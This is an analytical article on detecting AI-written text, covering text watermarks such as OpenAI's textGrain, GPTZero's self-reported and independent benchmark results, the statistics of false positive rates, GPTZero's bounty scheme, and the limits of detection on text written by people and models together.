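In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. A detector with the key counts the favoured words. A 200-word passage of unmarked text contains 100 on average, and 117 or more only about 1% of the time. If the model chooses favoured words 61% of the time, about 79% of its 200-word passages reach 117. A learner's plain style doesn't systematically raise or lower the count, because the key picks favoured words regardless of how common they are. But the method still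 fails on a list of prime numbers, because the model cannot choose a different next number.

OpenAI took more than three years to bring a text watermark to ChatGPT. In June 2026, its *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) listed marking tools for images as current work. Marking text then became a legal matter when the transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act took effect on 2 August. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (2026) reports that Anthropic, a rival company, began marking its model's text and images for users everywhere.

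OpenAI followed on 5 October with a watermark that Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) calls textGrain. Sharma's *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to add it within weeks to eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU. Business customers and developers who build on OpenAI's models could use it worldwide.

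*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%. For the school with 1,000 essays, it would flag 80 essays correctly and 9 wrongly, so about 90% of the flags would be right. This assumes that all 100 AI-written essays carry the watermark and are unedited. Editing weakens detection considerably, and the detector cannot identify text from a model that doesn't add the watermark.

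A watermark also doesn't settle whether AI-polished text should count as AI-generated, because an essay that ChatGPT has corrected may carry one even if the ideas and most of the wording are the student's. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The company gives researchers the first access to its detector. Teachers without that access still depend on programs such as GPTZero, which work without the model maker's cooperation.

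## Does GPTZero's case for detection hold up in tests?

GPTZero treats detection as an engineering problem that needs constant maintenance. New language models write differently, so the company retrains its classifier on their output, tests it every quarter and publishes the results. Adam and Cui, in *GPTZero AI Detection Benchmarking*, count 15 releases in 2025 and say that the detector often recognises text from a new model even before retraining. Independent tests largely support the claim that detectors can tell wholly human text from wholly AI-written text. They give much less support to the very low false positive rate that GPTZero now advertises. Detectors also make more mistakes when a person and a model have written a text together.

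### GPTZero's own tests

Retraining improves GPTZero's detector, which can be weak beforehand. After training on text from OpenAI's GPT-5, GPTZero reported that it caught 97.6% of that model's texts at a false positive rate of 1%, up from 95.0%. For one reasoning model, a type that works through a problem before answering, GPTZero reported that a retraining in 2025 improved recall by over 40%. Whether that means percentage points or a relative increase, the previous version must have missed more than a quarter of that model's texts.

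The main test in the February 2026 paper by Adam and colleagues covers five kinds of text. For each kind, the company used 1,000 human texts and generated 1,000 AI counterparts, 250 each with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast. Version 4.1b of the detector produced these results (the false positive rates follow from the published accuracy and recall):

| Kind of text | AI texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged | Gap between the rates |
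|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 99.2% | 0.4–0.5% | at least 0.987 |
| Creative writing | 97.4% | 0–0.1% | at least 0.973 |
| Essays | 99.7% | 0.1–0.2% | at least 0.995 |
| Reviews of scientific papers | 99.7% | 0% | 0.997 |
| Product reviews | 98.3% | 0% | 0.983 |

Apart from sampling error, the total variation distance (TV) between the human and AI texts is at least the gap in the last column. A TV above 0.97 allows nearly perfect detection, so the 2023 theorem was no practical obstacle for these texts.

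Other detectors did worse on the same material. Binoculars, an open-source program that compared the predictions of two Llama 2 models from 2023, had an AUROC of 0.49 on the paper reviews, no better than guessing, while GPTZero's was 0.999. Anyone who had tested only Binoculars might have concluded that AI-written reviews were undetectable. Pangram, GPTZero's main commercial rival, flagged almost no human texts but caught only 87% of the AI-written abstracts and 89% of the product reviews.

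The company also tested an older version of the detector on 1,100 human and 1,100 AI texts in 24 languages. The detector caught 97.6% of the AI texts and, according to Adam and Cui, wrongly flagged 0.09% of the human ones, or one text. TV must therefore be at least 0.975 for this collection as a whole. But an average of 46 human texts per language is too few to establish a low false positive rate for any one language. Even with no errors in 46 texts, the true rate could be as high as 6%.

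GPTZero also had an advantage in these tests because it designed them. The company wrote the prompts. Adam and Cui explain that it also takes the human texts for its benchmarks from its own database, though it tries to keep them out of the training data. Texts from the same sources as the training data are easier to classify than unfamiliar ones. Adam and colleagues acknowledge this and call such results "overly optimistic". They also warn that the lack of standard test sets creates a risk of cherry-picking.

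A later version, 4.3b, did even better, catching 99.6% of AI texts and wrongly flagging 0.08% of human texts. But those averages leave out one of the five kinds of text, scientific abstracts, which had produced most of the earlier version's false positives.

### The Chicago test and GPTZero's rerun

Jabarian and Imas, of the University of Chicago, tested GPTZero, Pangram, Originality.ai and an open-source detector in August 2025. They declared no conflicts of interest. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and had each of four models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) write a counterpart to every passage. GPTZero's errors varied by genre and length, even with a threshold chosen to suit each genre:

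| Genre | Average words in human passages | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 967 | 0.5% | 0–3.2% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0% | 0% |
| News | 460 | 1.0% | 0–1.7% |
| Blogs | 199 | 0.5% | 0–4.5% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 1.0% | 2.0–7.0% |
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 2.4% | 0.5–5.0% |

GPTZero did worse on short texts, as the theory predicts. Among passages of fewer than 50 words, it wrongly flagged about 3% of the human reviews and missed up to 20% of the AI ones. It also missed 44% of the very short news passages by Claude Opus 4, but that appears to be four passages out of nine.

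Using a single threshold of 0.5 for all genres, GPTZero caught 98.6% of the AI passages and wrongly flagged 0.71% of the human ones, or about 14. Pangram caught 98.1% and flagged no human passages. Both results require a TV of about 0.98, so independent researchers confirmed the central claim that the two kinds of text differ greatly. However, half of the human passages came from novels published before 2000, some so old that they have no full stops. Such differences from modern AI prose make detection easier but don't reflect whether a human or an AI wrote the text. The collection contains no student essays.

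GPTZero and Pangram differed most when Jabarian and Imas capped the false positive rate. With a cap of 0.5%, Pangram missed at most 0.35% of any model's passages, while GPTZero could meet the cap only by flagging nothing. Almost all of GPTZero's scores were close to 0 or 1, so its false positive rate was the same at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. No threshold could avoid flagging those human passages without also missing the AI ones. GPTZero exceeded the cap by only about five passages, since it wrongly flagged about 14 and the cap allowed nine. With a cap of 1%, GPTZero missed between 0.2% and 2.9% of AI passages, depending on the model that wrote them.

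GPTZero objected that the researchers had used the wrong output from its software. They had used the average of the sentence scores instead of the probability for the whole document. In 2026, GPTZero published new results as the "Chicago Booth Benchmark". The passages came from Jabarian and Imas, but GPTZero ran this comparison itself, with a version of its detector dated 18 December 2025. This time GPTZero came first. It and Pangram each wrongly flagged one human passage as AI, but GPTZero missed 52 AI passages and Pangram missed 85, out of 7,968.

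The rerun does not show how much the wrong output had hurt the detector's results, because GPTZero changed the output, the rule for turning it into a verdict and the detector version all at once. The passages had also been public for almost four months by then. The company says it did not explicitly train on them, though it does train on other texts of the same kinds. Testing the August version with the recommended output would have isolated the effect of the researchers' choice of output.

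Adam and Cui complain more generally that academics treat detectors as if they never changed. They point to a paper that tested a January 2025 version of GPTZero without naming the version in the text. Jabarian and Imas likewise identify the software interface they used but not the detector version behind it. The complaint is fair, but frequent releases also help the company dismiss unfavourable results as out of date. GPTZero has 15 releases a year, or one every three or four weeks, while an academic study takes months, so teachers usually rely on a version that no outsider has tested.

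GPTZero also has trouble detecting AI text that has been disguised with other tools. It missed about half or more of such text in most of the Chicago categories, although Adam and Cui report that version 4.3b caught 92% in the company's own test.

### Other outside tests

GPTZero reports that it also performed best when outside researchers compared four commercial detectors. Fortenbach, Wu, Mungra and Van Gelder, at the University of Washington, tested the detectors on control articles for *Large Language Model Authorship*, a 2026 study in the journal *Ophthalmology*, and chose GPTZero for the main study as a result. They found likely AI-generated text in 25.7% of the research articles they sampled from 2025 and in 21.6% of the commentaries, none of it disclosed.

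Some errors that would be unacceptable in an accusation are acceptable in an estimate like this. If GPTZero wrongly flagged 1% of human articles, that would explain at most one of the 25.7 percentage points. The researchers could still conclude that AI use was common, but they could not be sure whether any particular author had used it.

According to GPTZero, the newsletter Jackonomics also found GPTZero's detector more accurate than Pangram on edited AI writing. Both rankings may not be typical of outside tests, because GPTZero announced them itself and has little reason to advertise tests it lost.

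### One false positive in 50,000

GPTZero claims that version 5.0, released in November 2026, has a false positive rate below 1 in 50,000 for essay-length texts. That is far lower than the 0.24%, or about 1 in 400, it had reported in a comparison with Copyleaks and Originality.ai on 3,000 texts. Pangram advertises a rate of about 1 in 10,000 and contrasts this with an earlier GPTZero figure of 1 in 100.

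Very low rates are hard to prove because even a large test may contain no errors by luck. If the true false positive rate is p, the chance of n independent human texts all passing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A perfect result on 1,000 texts therefore only shows that the rate is probably below 0.3%, or 1 in 333. To support a rate below 1 in 50,000, GPTZero would need to test about 150,000 human texts without an error, or about 237,000 with one error. A university that checks 50,000 human essays a year would expect one wrongly flagged essay at the claimed rate, but 150 at 0.3%.

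The announcement of version 5.0 gives no sample size for the claim. The 13,461 error-free texts by non-native writers in the company's own tests are less than a tenth of the number needed. GPTZero has enough data for a larger test, but it would have to use human texts that were not in the detector's training data.

Even a correct average false positive rate could hide a serious problem for some writers. Suppose GPTZero wrongly flags 1 in 500 essays by a group that writes 1% of all essays, and none by anyone else. The overall rate would be 1 in 50,000, but the group's rate would be 100 times higher.

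### What the bounty can show

GPTZero backs its claim with cash prizes for false positives. It offers $1,000 to the first person who finds a suitable text of at least 750 consecutive words, written in 2020 or earlier. An archived web page, a book edition or a Google Doc with a record of its writing can serve as evidence of the text's age. The company also pays $100 for each published human text of at least 300 words that it accepts. For both prizes, version 5.0 must score the text as at least 75% AI. The company excludes machine translations, repeated phrases and other trick passages. A separate prize of $1,000 a month rewards research with GPTZero, including comparisons with other detectors.

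The bounty page lists no paid claims. Even if many people had tried, this would be weak evidence for the advertised rate, because searching at random is a poor investment. At the prices Jabarian and Imas recorded in 2025, scanning a 750-word text cost about 10 cents. Scanning 50,000 texts to find one false positive would cost about $5,000, for a prize of $1,000. A random search would be profitable only if the true rate were above about 1 in 10,000. GPTZero does, however, offer researchers free access.

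A successful claim would prove that GPTZero can wrongly flag a particular kind of writing, but a few such claims could not establish how often this happens. People looking for prizes will concentrate on texts that seem likely to fool the detector, such as formulaic prose, so the bounty is more useful for finding weaknesses than for estimating an error rate.

The rules also exclude the people with the most at stake, since a student whom GPTZero wrongly flags for an unpublished essay written this year cannot claim either prize. The company has good reason to prefer old texts, because few people could have used a language model before 2020, but testing on old texts cannot show whether the detector is fair to today's students.

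### When people and models write together

Most of these tests use texts that either a person or a model wrote alone. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) studied texts that people wrote with a model's help, which is closer to how people use AI. They asked 99 participants to write essays and scientific texts in an editor that logged every change. In each session, participants wrote one text unaided and then three with a language model, which could continue or revise a passage on request.

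The final collection has 362 texts, including 95 that people wrote alone. On average, a model supplied about half of each text, and authorship switched between person and model 23 times. The researchers then applied several definitions of AI text to the same collection. The F1 score in the table combines the share of AI text that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are right, and 1 is perfect:

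| What counts as AI text | GPTZero F1 | GPTZero false positives | Pangram F1 | Pangram false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A document at least half AI-written | 0.91 | 11.5% | 0.93 | 15.5% |
| A sentence at least half AI-written | 0.87 | 18.1% | 0.85 | 33.5% |
| An AI sentence that answers the assigned question or supplies a key idea | 0.45 | 50.0% | 0.44 | 56.1% |
| An AI sentence written for any purpose except polishing | 0.26 | 54.3% | 0.25 | 60.1% |

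Neither GPTZero nor Pangram is clearly better. The scores for whole documents imply that GPTZero flagged 192 of the 214 texts that were at least half AI-written and 17 of the other 148, while Pangram flagged more of each, 207 and 23.

Some of those 17 false positives may have been texts written partly by AI. About 53 of the 148 texts contained some AI writing, though less than half, and the researchers treated every verdict except Human as AI. If a model wrote 40% of a text, GPTZero's Mixed label would be correct by the company's definition but a false positive by the researchers'. When scoring individual sentences, the researchers also counted it as an error if GPTZero declined to judge one.

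The last two definitions, which depend on whether the student or the model supplied the ideas and whether the student used AI in a permitted way, are closest to what many teachers care about. Both detectors did badly on them because they look for signs of machine wording, and a model could write the same sentence whether the student asked it to improve an argument or invent one. Retraining on more text from new models cannot solve this because the missing evidence is in the student's request, not in the finished text.

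### Evidence that people can check

Dycke and colleagues could tell who had written each word because their text editor had recorded the writing process. GPTZero's writing record also lets a teacher replay how a document developed. The bounty rules accept such a replay as proof that a passage is old and unmodified, so in this case the company trusts a document's history over its detector's result. A replay can also support a student's account of drafts and revisions, but it does not prove where the student's ideas came from.

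Lichtenberg reports that Tian calls detection an "initial response" and a sort of "band-aid". Tian credits the journalist John McPhee, who taught him at Princeton, with showing him the importance of successive drafts.

GPTZero also searches for invented citations, which language models can produce. Its investigators have found them in government reports, conference papers and reports by Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC. According to Lichtenberg, in January 2026 they reported more than 100 invented citations in papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. On its bounty page, GPTZero makes the larger claim that more than 100 accepted papers contained invented material.

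Readers can check whether a citation is invented by looking for the source, but they cannot verify a detector's score that way. An invented citation is a fault no matter who wrote the text. It does not prove that a model wrote the rest, since the author may have used AI only for the bibliography. Checking citations would also miss a paper written entirely by AI that cites only real work.
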